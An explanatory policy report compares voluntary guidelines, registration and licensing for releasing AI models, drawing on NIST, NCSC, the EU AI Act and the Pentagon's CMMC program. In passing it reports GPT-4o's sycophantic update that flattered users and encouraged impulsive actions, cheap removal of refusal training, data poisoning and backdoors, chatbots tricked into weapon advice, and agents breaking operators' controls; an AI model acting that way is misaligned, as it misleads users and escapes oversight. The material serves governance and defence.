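# Voluntary Guidelines or Mandatory Licensing for Releasing AI Models

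## What a release is, and the ways a government can govern it

Governments try to influence how companies release AI models through methods that range from voluntary guidelines, which developers can choose to follow, to mandatory licensing, which makes it illegal to release a model without the government's permission. Many of the rules in force in 2026 fall between the two. For example, California requires large developers to publish their safety practices, and the European Commission can ask a company to take a model off the market. How much any such rule can achieve depends heavily on what the developer releases, particularly whether it releases the model's weights.

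### What changes hands

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns a user's prompt into an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs little, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the company that made it, and can also alter it.

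Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access, from least to most open: models that nobody outside the company can use, staged release, hosted applications, programming interfaces, downloadable models and fully open models. The important distinction for a regulator is whether people outside the company can download the model.

Until then, the developer offers the model as a service. A user's prompt travels to the company's computers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. The company can filter prompts and answers, watch for misuse and close accounts. A model offered this way is called closed. Its weights can still be stolen or leaked, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025.

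A developer may also release a model to a few selected partners first, to find flaws before the public has it. If the partners use the model through the developer's own interface, the developer can cut off access at any time, but if they receive the weights, it has little control beyond a contract with known recipients.

With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them on their own machines. Researchers can examine the model, hospitals and law firms can keep sensitive data in-house, and people who could never afford to train a model can adapt one to a minority language. But the user also controls the safeguards. Users can easily switch off filters that ship with the weights, and they can undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a small set of new examples. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024)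 puts the cost of removing such guardrails at under $200.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source," which in software implies that users get everything they need to rebuild and change the product. Most open-weight developers keep their training data and training code private. As Nobel and colleagues explain, outsiders can then adjust the model but cannot retrain it from scratch or move it to a different architecture. The distinction matters legally because the EU's AI Act relaxes some documentation duties for open-source models.

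The difference between a service and a download is clearest when a developer needs to withdraw a model. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to do anything. In 2024, Microsoft tried to withdraw WizardLM 2, an open-weight model that its researchers had released without a required safety test. Microsoft deleted the files within hours, but 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and reposted it elsewhere.

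When the main hosting platforms remove a model, many casual users will not find another copy, but determined users will. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, see no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it could neither add protections to these two open-weight models nor revoke access to them after release. Any rule meant to make an open-weight model safer therefore has to apply mainly before the model is uploaded.

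### The instruments

Developers have traditionally chosen the level of access themselves, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes of earlier research on staged release. Governments can intervene in that choice in at least eight ways, which the table lists in their typical form, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | Who decides on release | When a check happens | Who must show what | What follows a breach |
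|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure-development guideline | Developer | No check | Nobody has to show anything | No penalty |
| Pledge | Developer | When the developer promised one | Developer shows the public that it kept its word | Criticism, lost trust |
| Attestation | Developer | After signing, if anyone looks | Developer signs a statement that it meets a standard | Liability for a false statement, lost contracts |
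| Certification | Developer, though a buyer or a law may insist on the certificate | Usually before the sale or contract | Developer satisfies an outside assessor | Loss of the certificate and of business that depends on it |
| Disclosure duty | Developer | Mostly after publication | Developer gives a true account of its practices | Fines |
| Registration | Developer, once it has filed | Filing before release, scrutiny afterward | Developer files complete and accurate facts | Fines, suspension |
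| Blocking power | Developer, unless the government intervenes | Before or after release | Government gives grounds for concern | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Release license | Government | Before release | Developer shows that it meets the government's standard | Refusal or loss of the license, penalties for releasing without one |

Attestation shows why the order is only rough. A signature alone is a weak safeguard, but a law can back it with strong enforcement. Under the AI Act, companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems (finished products for sensitive uses, not the models inside them) need a declaration that the system conforms to the law. According to the European Commission's summary of *Article 83*, if the declaration is missing or wrong, the authority first sets a deadline for correcting it, then restricts the system or takes it off the market if the company does not comply.

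Disclosure and registration both involve handing over information. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) separate the two by audience, with disclosure mainly informing the public and registration informing the government. The fullest proposal for registration comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who first made it in July 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Under the version in Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), developers of the most advanced models would confidentially tell a national registry each model's size, the data and computing power that went into it, the tests they ran and the risks they know of. Models would not have to pass any test to be registered. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as employers do for hiring someone without checking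 their right to work. The government could then quickly halt a model's commercial use by suspending its registration.

This would work best for closed models, where a buyer's software could check the registry each time it calls the model. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for internal use should also have to check. The scheme would be even harder to apply to a private user with a copy on a home computer.

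Registration also needs somebody to read the filings and act on them. Guha and colleagues cite the American register of clinical trials, where a study of a sample of trials found that almost 55% violated reporting rules. Penalties could reach thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided imposing them.

A blocking power leaves the developer free to release a model until the government objects. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, for example, says the European Commission may, where necessary, request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Under a release license, the developer must wait for approval, just as a company that wants to sell a vaccine in the United States must submit its studies and wait for the Food and Drug Administration to finish its review. The difference is greatest when the agency is slow or short of staff, because its inaction would allow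 a release under a blocking power but prevent one under a license. A blocking power is also far less useful for an open-weight model once it has been released.

Licensing also raises the question of what counts as a release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, and the one that went wrong had passed the company's usual tests. Guha and colleagues ask how large an update must be before the developer has to apply again. Requiring a new license for every update would make repairs wait in the same queue as new models, but if no update needs one, the model in use may no longer be the one the agency approved. Some proposals would require a license before training begins, on the grounds that a model can cause harm through theft or internal use even if the company never offers it to the public.

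The names of these instruments don't reliably show how strict they are. In the United States, pesticide "registration" is really a license, because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits before approving a product. Guha and colleagues add that a disclosure requirement can amount to a license, or even a ban, if complying is expensive enough.

### Two meanings of "license"

Nearly every open-weight model comes with a copyright license, in which the developer sets the terms for using, changing and sharing the model. This license is unrelated to government permission. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a standard, permissive software license. Meta wrote its own terms for Llama 3.2, which forbid certain uses and require any company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to get separate permission from Meta. In *Unlocking the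 Weights*, the law firm Cooley warns businesses that such custom terms are increasingly common and may limit commercial use, require attribution or forbid using the model to build a competitor.

A copyright license can forbid dangerous uses, but the developer has to enforce it and often cannot see who is running the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms prohibited. A restrictive copyright license is therefore not a substitute for a safety rule.

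### Deciding which models a rule covers

Few people want to apply the heaviest rules to every model. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on the hosting site Hugging Face in July 2025, far more than any agency could examine. Most proposals are therefore "risk-based," meaning that duties grow with the likelihood and severity of harm. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, describes the AI Act as imposing stricter requirements on systems that pose higher risks, up to an outright ban on some practices.

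That is manageable for a product with one purpose. But a general-purpose model may be used to draft contracts or write malware, and its developer cannot list the uses in advance. Lawmakers therefore use thresholds as a proxy for a risk they cannot measure directly.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest measure to administer. The developer can estimate it before training starts, and it gives a single figure to compare with the legal threshold. But it measures the effort put into training rather than the model's abilities. Guha and colleagues note that better methods can give smaller models abilities that once required large ones, so a fixed threshold goes out of date and regulators have to keep lowering it. Hadfield and her coauthors set their original threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the government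 lacked knowledge of models beyond that point. They did not claim that danger began there.

Tested capability is closer to the actual worry, which is what the model can do in, say, biology or hacking, but it is hard to measure. Guha and colleagues found no agreed standard for quantifying catastrophic risk, and some early attempts look naive. One 2024 proposal would have counted a model as advanced if it scored at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college entrance test. A model can also fall below the threshold on release day and cross it later, after someone fine-tunes it or connects it to better tools. The developer of a closed model can test it again when that happens, but changes to an open-weight model may take place on a stranger's computer.

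Company size, measured by revenue or number of users, is easy to verify, and using it spares small firms the paperwork. But it is a better indicator of who can afford to comply than of whose model is dangerous. A small company can release a capable model, and a downstream developer, someone who adapts another company's model, can remove that model's safeguards for very little money. Lawmakers therefore often combine size with one of the other measures.

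### Two errors

Wherever the threshold for release is set, a regime can err by allowing the release of a dangerous model or by holding back a safe one. Better testing reduces both errors, whereas moving the threshold without better testing reduces one and increases the other.

Suppose that a model has probability *p* of being dangerous, that releasing it would do harm *H* if it is dangerous, and that holding it back would forgo benefits *B* if it is safe. Holding it back is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *B*/(*H* + *B*). If the harm would be nine times the benefit, the model should be held back whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. If the harm would be 99 times the benefit, the threshold drops to 1%.

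Nobody can estimate these figures with much confidence, but they show why the form of release matters. For a closed model, *H* covers the harm done before the company notices and withdraws the model, while for an open-weight model it covers any harm done with the copies after release. Wrongly withholding weights is also easier to undo than wrongly releasing them, because the developer can publish withheld weights later.

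On the other hand, *B* may well be larger for open weights because researchers and smaller firms gain from them. *H* should include only the harm that this release adds, which the literature calls marginal risk. If an equally capable model is already available for download, withholding a second one protects very little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts marginal risk as one way to judge a release but warns that a series of small increases, each acceptable compared with the model before it, can add up to a large one.

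Judging a rule therefore means asking what it requires of a developer and when, whether it covers open-weight models, and whether its remedies still work once the weights are public. It also means asking how developers responded, and whether the evidence comes from an outside check or only from the companies' own accounts.

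## Government guidelines for secure AI development

Secure-development guidelines are published advice on protecting a model and its data, code and weights, from design to retirement. Most of this advice comes from cybersecurity specialists, who mainly want to stop outsiders from stealing a model, tampering with it or using it to break into other systems. Only one of the main documents focuses on people who use a working model to do harm.

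### The main documents

In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from 16 other countries published the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Contributors included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The advice applies to all types of AI systems, not just frontier models (CISA, 2023), and covers their design, development, deployment and operation. NCSC and CISA place most of the responsibility on suppliers of AI components, because users further down the supply chain usually cannot see enough to judge the risks.

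In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a more detailed document, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), which adapts its existing framework for writing secure software to AI. The document, usually called SP 800-218A, lists 48 tasks, gives each a priority and adds AI-specific advice to most of them. Six tasks are new, and five of those concern training data or weights. President Biden had requested the document in an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. But NIST had issued the document under its duties in a 2014 information-security law, and it remained available.

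In January 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned the 2023 advice into something closer to a standard, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The code has 13 principles and adds a final stage, the disposal of old models and data. Many provisions use the word "shall," but these are requirements only for organizations that choose to follow the code.

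ETSI, one of three standards organizations that the EU officially recognizes, based *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) on the British code. ETSI had a first version ready in April 2025, within three months of the code, and adopted the text as a European Standard on December 8, 2025. National standards bodies then had until September 30, 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard is still voluntary for AI developers, and Estonia's standards body lists no directive or regulation linked to it. DSIT (2025) promised to update the British code to match ETSI's text, but had not done so by March 2026.

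*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or AI 800-1, is NIST's draft guidance on misuse. A dual-use foundation model is a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build a biological weapon. The US AI Safety Institute, a NIST body later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), issued a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. An update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) describes the draft as still active in August 2025. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version.

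### Theft and misuse

In AI 800-1, NIST distinguishes unauthorized access from unauthorized use. Unauthorized access means entering a system without the right to do so, as when a hacker copies a model's weights. Unauthorized use means doing something forbidden with legitimate access, as when a paying customer tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon. Encryption and access controls help prevent unauthorized access, but they don't stop legitimate users from misusing the model.

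Apart from AI 800-1, the documents are mostly about defending against hackers. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that SP 800-218A addresses only cybersecurity risk. NCSC and CISA ask providers to run security tests before release but leave safety tests out of scope, and they mention malicious use in only one sentence. DSIT recommends telling users which uses are prohibited.

This emphasis on preventing theft and unauthorized access suits closed models better than open ones. Once anyone may download a model's weights, theft is no longer a concern and nearly all access is authorized. But misuse is hardest to prevent in open-weight models, because the developer can neither monitor users nor cut off their access. A company could carry out every task in SP 800-218A and still publish a model that helps someone make a weapon.

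### One developer's path through SP 800-218A

Suppose a 20-person company wants to release an open-weight model that answers pharmacists' questions. It plans to fine-tune another company's open-weight model on material from the web and post the new weights. Booth and colleagues stress that SP 800-218A is not a checklist, so the company may adapt or skip whatever does not suit its risks. If it took the advice seriously, it would do roughly the following.

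The company would begin with threat modeling, which means writing down who might attack the model, how they would do it and what damage would follow. Booth and colleagues' examples include theft of the weights, prompts designed to overload the system and attacks through a supplier. This company would probably worry most about a base model that arrives with malicious code inside, and about data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material for the model to learn from, such as false dosage advice on websites the company is likely to collect.

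The company would then confirm where the base model came from, check that nobody had altered the file, and scan and test it before use. NCSC and CISA explain that opening a file of model weights can let an attacker run code on the user's machine. They advise treating other people's weights as untrusted software and isolating them from other systems.

The company would next check the training data for signs of poisoning or tampering, using automatic tools and perhaps a person who reads samples. It would record where the data came from and note which parts have no known origin. For public data, DSIT recommends that developers record at least the source, such as a web page's address, and the date and time of collection. If someone later reports that a website was poisoned, the company can find out whether it trained on that site.

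During training, the company would protect the model's weights. Booth and colleagues recommend storing them apart from the training data and allowing only indirect access, so that an employee can query the model but not copy its weights. They also suggest encryption, approval by more than one person for sensitive actions, and computers with no network connection.

Booth and colleagues ask developers to monitor the integrity of all weights, meaning that nobody has changed them, but to monitor confidentiality only for closed models. Exempting open models makes sense once their weights are public, but it is risky before release. The company is still testing then, and if the tests go badly it may decide to keep the model private, which it cannot do if someone has already copied the weights. Integrity matters right up to the upload, because an attacker who altered the weights before then would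 cause the company to distribute the altered version from its official page.

The company would also record the model's components, including the base model and the training software, and archive the files for each release. It would digitally sign the weights or publish a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that is computed from the weights and changes if anyone alters them.

Before release, someone who had no part in the design would review it. The company would scan the model for malware and hidden backdoors and test it for vulnerabilities, for example by red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. It would test again whenever it retrained the model or added data. DSIT recommends using independent testers. These are all security tests, so a team following SP 800-218A might check whether a carefully worded prompt can make the model reveal private records from its training data without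 checking whether the model would help a user poison somebody.

### After the upload

Once the company posts the weights, some of this work keeps its value and some stops mattering.

| Practice | Does it still work? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the weights secret | No | Anyone may download them |
| Publishing a hash or signature | Yes, for users who check it | It reveals an altered copy but does not stop people from making or sharing one |
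| Recording data and components | Yes | The company can still trace a flaw to its source |
| Testing before release | Partly | The results apply to the original file, not to versions that others fine-tune |
| Logging inputs and outputs | Only on the company's own service | Prompts typed on other people's computers never reach the company |
| Taking reports of flaws | Yes | Users and researchers can still contact the company |
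| Repairing or withdrawing the model | Partly | The company can post a corrected version but cannot replace old copies |

The loss of logging is serious. Booth and colleagues recommend recording and analyzing all of a model's inputs and outputs as a high priority.

Repair is also much harder. SP 800-218A recommends deciding in advance when to stop using a model and return to an earlier version. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in about a day. With the pharmacists' model, each user would have to hear about the fault, download the new version and install it. NCSC and CISA recommend automatic updates by default. An app built on the model could have them, but a file of weights cannot update itself. DSIT comes closest to dealing with this by asking developers to supply security updates "where possible" and to have contingency plans for when they cannot. It also warns that some of its provisions are less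 applicable to open-source models, and refers developers to a separate implementation guide.

Reports of flaws become more useful after a company releases a model's weights openly, because outsiders can examine the weights and the company has few other ways to learn of problems. Booth and colleagues recommend telling users how to report faults, monitoring public databases for vulnerabilities in AI software, and having a policy for disclosing and fixing any problems found. The company would then look for the root cause, which is easier if it has kept its training data and records. It still cannot ensure that a warning reaches everyone with a copy of the model.

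NIST's priorities show the same bias toward closed models. Booth and colleagues give high priority to guarding weights and training data, medium priority to publishing hashes and sharing a model's provenance, and low priority to archiving each release. An open-weight developer could reasonably give hashes, provenance and archiving higher priority, since these measures still help users after the model is uploaded. Booth and colleagues allow for such changes and call their priorities a starting point.

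### NIST's advice on misuse

Under AI 800-1, a developer forecasts its model's capabilities before training, mainly by studying similar models already in use. It then writes threat profiles, each describing who might misuse the model, what tasks they would have to complete, where the model would help them and what harm would result. The developer estimates how likely and severe that harm is, counting only the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond what existing tools already pose.

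Once a model exists, testers try to get the best performance they can from it, including by fine-tuning it. Red teams attack the safeguards with each level of access that a real attacker might have, up to direct control of the weights. For the pharmacists' model, they would test a version with its refusals removed. The developer then compares the remaining risk with the level it is willing to accept, allowing a margin for attack methods that may be discovered later. If the risk is too high, the developer changes or delays the release.

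NIST suggests that a developer consider offering a model through its own interface to learn about its effects before releasing the weights, because the options for rolling back a published model are "severely limited." It also suggests filtering dangerous material out of the training data and using training methods that make safeguards harder to remove. Once the weights are public, NIST can recommend little more than collecting reports of misuse and working with hosting platforms against versions built to cause harm.

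However, NIST leaves the most important decision, whether to release a model's weights, to the developer. The draft sets no level of risk at which a company should keep its weights private and refers only to the organization's own risk tolerance. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore both follow the draft and reach opposite decisions about release. NIST also concedes that safeguards are often brittle and that test results may not carry over to the real world.

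### Who follows the guidelines

None of these documents requires developers to report whether they follow it, so evidence of adoption has to come from surveys or the companies themselves. The figures the British government published with its code measure support for the code rather than adoption. Its consultation ran from May 15 to August 9, 2024 and drew 123 responses, according to DSIT. According to the NCSC presentation *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, 80% of respondents supported the government's approach, 11% opposed it and 9% did not know. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

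These respondents chose to take part, and agreeing with a principle does not require acting on it, so their answers are weak evidence about how many developers encrypt their weights or publish hashes. The presentation also mentions a survey of organizations, but the government used that survey to prepare the code, so it cannot show whether anyone later adopted the code.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May 2026 meeting where more than 400 participants discussed topics including gaps in how organizations prepare for AI incidents ("SI" stands for "super intelligence," the term NIST now uses). Their views may help NIST write better advice, but the meeting was not an audit of who follows the existing advice.

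### The case for guidelines, and the reply

Agencies can write and revise guidelines quickly. In October 2026, for example, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* set out ten voluntary practices for when an AI agent breaks its operator's controls without being told to. The agencies advise developers to monitor for such behavior, shut it down, check that containment holds before resuming and notify the government. They could address this danger, which is distinct from theft and misuse, without waiting for a legislature. Because the advice concerns training and testing, it is equally useful to developers of open-weight and closed models.

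Revision can also correct mistakes. When NIST published the first draft of its misuse guidance, AI 800-1, Abbate and Lekas, writing for the software trade group SIIA, objected that treating all models alike could produce blanket recommendations that did not suit every system. Six months after that draft, in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST announced that it had drawn on comments from more than 70 experts, given more weight to marginal risk and adapted the advice to open models. Revision is not always quick, though, and the second draft has apparently never become final. NIST is under pressure to work faster. In Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), an official involved in its AI security guidance described speed as the administration's priority.

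Voluntary guidelines also save small developers money. The company with the pharmacists' model does not need a license or have to wait for approval, and NIST accepts in AI 800-1 that practices may vary with a developer's size and resources. But NCSC and CISA admit that building in security from the start takes significant resources throughout a system's life, so part of the saving comes from leaving out the expensive parts of the advice.

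The third benefit is that later rules, such as a certification requirement, can build on the guidelines. Booth and colleagues suggest that a buyer and a developer could agree on who carries out each task in SP 800-218A and how each will attest that it has done so. ETSI's standard has a companion document on assessing whether an AI system conforms to it.

An obvious objection to voluntary guidelines is that nobody checks whether companies follow them. This matters less where the advice matches a company's own interests. The developer of an expensive closed model, for example, has good reason to guard the weights whether or not an agency tells it to. It has less reason to pay for precautions against misuse, because other people would suffer most of the harm. Voluntary advice is therefore likely to be weakest where other people have the most to lose.

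A company's internal rules can fail without an outside check. Microsoft had contributed to the 2023 guidelines, but its researchers released WizardLM 2 without the safety test the company required. The guidelines would not have prevented this, because they do not cover safety tests and because Microsoft did not have to show anyone its results before uploading the model.

To check compliance, a government would also have to turn the guidelines into fixed requirements and decide who verifies them, because an inspector can do little with guidance that lets a company adapt or omit whatever it judges unsuitable. The US Defense Department has done this with another NIST guideline, SP 800-171, by writing it into its contracts.

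## Security rules for US defense contractors: from self-assessment to certification

SP 800-171 sets out 110 requirements for protecting "controlled unclassified information" (CUI) on computers that the government does not own. CUI is sensitive government information that is not secret but that laws or government policies single out for protection. The requirements, which are not about AI, cover matters such as who can log in, how a company finds weaknesses in its network and what it does after a break-in. The Defense Department first took contractors' word that they met the standard, then planned to have outsiders check, and in July 2026 suspended the outside checks.

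About 200,000 companies supply the department, and roughly three-quarters of them are small businesses, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Since 2016, the department has required contractors that hold CUI to meet all 110 requirements. A standard contract clause, 252.204-7012, imposes this duty and requires companies to report cyberattacks. For years, though, the department had no routine way to check whether a company complied before awarding it a contract.

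### What the auditors found

The DoD Office of Inspector General tested contractors' compliance at the Secretary of Defense's request. For its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had defense contracts worth at least $1 million. They excluded 17 because their contracts had expired or they kept no CUI on their own networks. The auditors assessed security at the other nine and revisited a tenth company from an earlier audit.

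The auditors found deficiencies at the nine companies, including failures to use multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password), weak passwords, unfixed network flaws and poor protection of CUI on removable drives. The auditors did not choose the sample statistically, so their results cannot be used to estimate what share of the 12,075 fell short. They also found that the department's contracting offices had no process for verifying a company's security before awarding a contract and did not always know which contracts involved CUI. The department therefore could not tell whether contractors were protecting its information.

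The auditors and the department also disagreed about how strict the rules could be. The auditors wanted passwords of at least 15 characters and accounts that lock after three failed logins. The chief information officer's office replied that federal rules on CUI prohibited these requirements. The DoD Office of Inspector General still lists two of the audit's recommendations as open, and at least one of them stems from this dispute.

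From November 30, 2020, an interim rule required contracting officers to verify that a company had implemented SP 800-171 before giving it a new contract. For most companies this meant scoring themselves. A company that met all 110 requirements got 110 points. Others lost one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, depending on its importance, so a score could be negative. Companies filed their scores in a Defense Department database. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* points out a large gap in the rule, which did not cover existing contracts unless the department extended them.

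*DOD Contractors*, a guide by the law firm Schwabe, warns that filings in the database are subject to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that defraud it. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a contractor called Logzone settled allegations that it had given itself a nearly perfect score. Logzone paid roughly $500,000 after a Defense Department audit found the score wildly inaccurate. The case involves only one company, but the audit directly compared a score with actual practice. The case also suggests that the threat of liability works only if companies expect an audit.

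### Certification by outsiders

The 2019 audit led the department to create the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program, or CMMC, which Congress also called for in that year's defense legislation. CMMC added few security requirements, and its main purpose was to check that companies met the ones already in their contracts. GAO describes three levels, with two versions of the second.

| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
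|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a federal contract | 15 | The company itself | Every year |
| 2 (self) | CUI unrelated to defense | 110 | The company itself | Every three years |
| 2 (certified) | Defense-related CUI | 110 | An authorized private firm | Every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | 134 | The Defense Department's own assessors | Every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. The office making the purchase chooses the level, and a bidder must have reached it by the time the department awards the contract. The private assessment firms need authorization from The Cyber AB, an accreditation body under contract with the department. Government assessors must examine each firm's own security against the same 110 requirements before the firm can assess anyone else.

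Setting up the certification program took nearly six years. Contractors objected to the cost and complexity of the first version, so the department announced a simpler one in November 2021. The rule creating the program took effect in December 2024 (Federal Register, 2025), and the rule putting it into contracts took effect on November 10, 2025. Phase I began that day, with companies mostly assessing themselves. Phase II, with certification by private firms, would have begun a year later, followed by government assessments for the most sensitive work in 2027 and full coverage in 2028.

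Estimates of the cost varied widely. The Defense Department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The Small Business Administration estimated that third-party certification would cost a small firm up to about $593,800, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). These estimates may not be comparable, because the department's figures cover only the assessment and the higher one may include preparing for it.

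There were also too few assessors. The department expected roughly 80,000 companies to need certification under Phase II (Poireault, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*, 2026). GAO counted 92 authorized assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. If 80,000 companies each needed an assessment every three years, each firm would have to complete about 290 a year, or more than one every working day. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the program needed thousands of third-party assessors.

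GAO warned in March 2026 that the department had not documented what it would do if private firms could not meet the demand. Officials pointed out that they could waive the requirement, but GAO replied that frequent waivers would defeat the program's purpose of verifying compliance.

### The suspension

The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, suspended Phase II on July 13, 2026, four months before it was due to start. In its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026), the department blamed "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" and said CMMC was driving innovative companies out of defense work. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also cited "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity," the trade publication MeriTalk reported. Contractors still had to meet SP 800-171 and assess themselves,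 and the government would do some assessments itself.

Stopping the program took far less time than building it. The July memorandum suspending it left the underlying regulations in force, NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* explains. Officials stopped using their discretion to require the higher types of assessment. On September 3, the department ordered contracting officers to remove third-party assessments from contracts, a step that Washington Technology says will be harder to reverse. *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Florida assessment firm sued in December, arguing that the department had bypassed public rulemaking.

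The department also asked for comments and received more than 1,100. According to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, Davies said that over half of the respondents favored the pause and some reform. That is unsurprising if many of them were companies that would have had to pay for certification. Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* that this was the wrong moment to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB, which has an obvious interest in the program's survival, defended its private-sector approach as the opposite of bureaucracy but accepted that the program should cut unnecessary costs and duplicate paperwork.

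Davies's main criticism of CMMC was that compliance does not equal security, because an assessment shows a company's defenses at one moment while threats keep changing. This is a fair criticism of a check done every three years, but it applies equally to the self-assessments the department kept, which at Level 2 are also done every three years. Removing the outside assessor does not solve this problem, though continuous monitoring might. Assessors raised the more practical problem of how the department would prove that contractors follow the rules, which Davies acknowledged was still unresolved.

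In October, the task force reviewing CMMC outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the program's problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Most respondents to a survey by Redspin, an assessment firm, already had Level 2 certification or were still working toward it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. A year earlier, a survey by the compliance company CyberSheath had found that only 1% of contractors felt fully prepared for Phase II audits, Poireault reports. Both firms sell services to companies seeking certification, and the two surveys measured different things, so they cannot show how much readiness improved. The department stopped mandatory certification before it began, so there is not yet a way to judge whether it would have reduced break-ins.

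### Software suppliers: a signature, then no common rule

Civilian agencies had meanwhile tried a less demanding method. In September 2022, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and management, told agencies to obtain a signed statement from software producers before using their products. The producer attested that it followed certain practices from NIST's framework for secure software development, which SP 800-218A adapts to AI. According to MeriTalk, the White House approved a standard form for these statements in March 2024.

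OMB withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026. Its director, Russell Vought, called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security, as Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) reports. He also said it kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and failed to address the dangers of insecure hardware. Each agency now decides what to ask for and may still use the form. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, expects the change to create more uncertainty for companies that sell software to the government.

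Before the withdrawal, the administration had already dropped a plan to write the attestation into federal purchasing regulations, and many in the industry took that as a sign of its disapproval, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

Not everyone in the industry found the form a burden. Lipner, the executive director of SAFECode, an industry group for software security, wrote that the group had mainly been concerned that the attestation covered only part of NIST's framework. Lipner argued that a company with a mature security program would almost certainly meet the framework's requirements and produce the evidence as part of its normal work. This argument works well for large, established suppliers but less well for a small company that would have to build such a program first.

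Vought had a point when he called the process unproven, since a signature does not show that a company does what it has signed. The 2019 audit had found the same weakness among defense contractors. The Defense Department responded by planning outside checks, whereas OMB removed the common requirement. By September 2026, after the CMMC suspension, neither group of suppliers faced a general requirement for outside certification of its security practices.

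### How far the comparison carries over to AI

A government could certify an AI developer's protection of its model weights in much the same way. An assessor can check whether the company encrypts the weights, requires two people to approve sensitive actions and limits who can log in. The password dispute shows that assessors and companies can still disagree about a fixed list of requirements, but they can at least check the same setting to see whether it is on.

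Tests for dangerous capabilities differ because a negative result can be ambiguous. If an assessor spends a week trying to get a model to help design a biological weapon and fails, the model may lack the ability, or the assessor may not have found the right prompt or fine-tuned the model well enough. Without agreed tests to settle the question, a certificate might reflect the quality of the testing more than the danger of the model. If companies could choose among assessors with different methods, they would also have a reason to pick the least demanding one.

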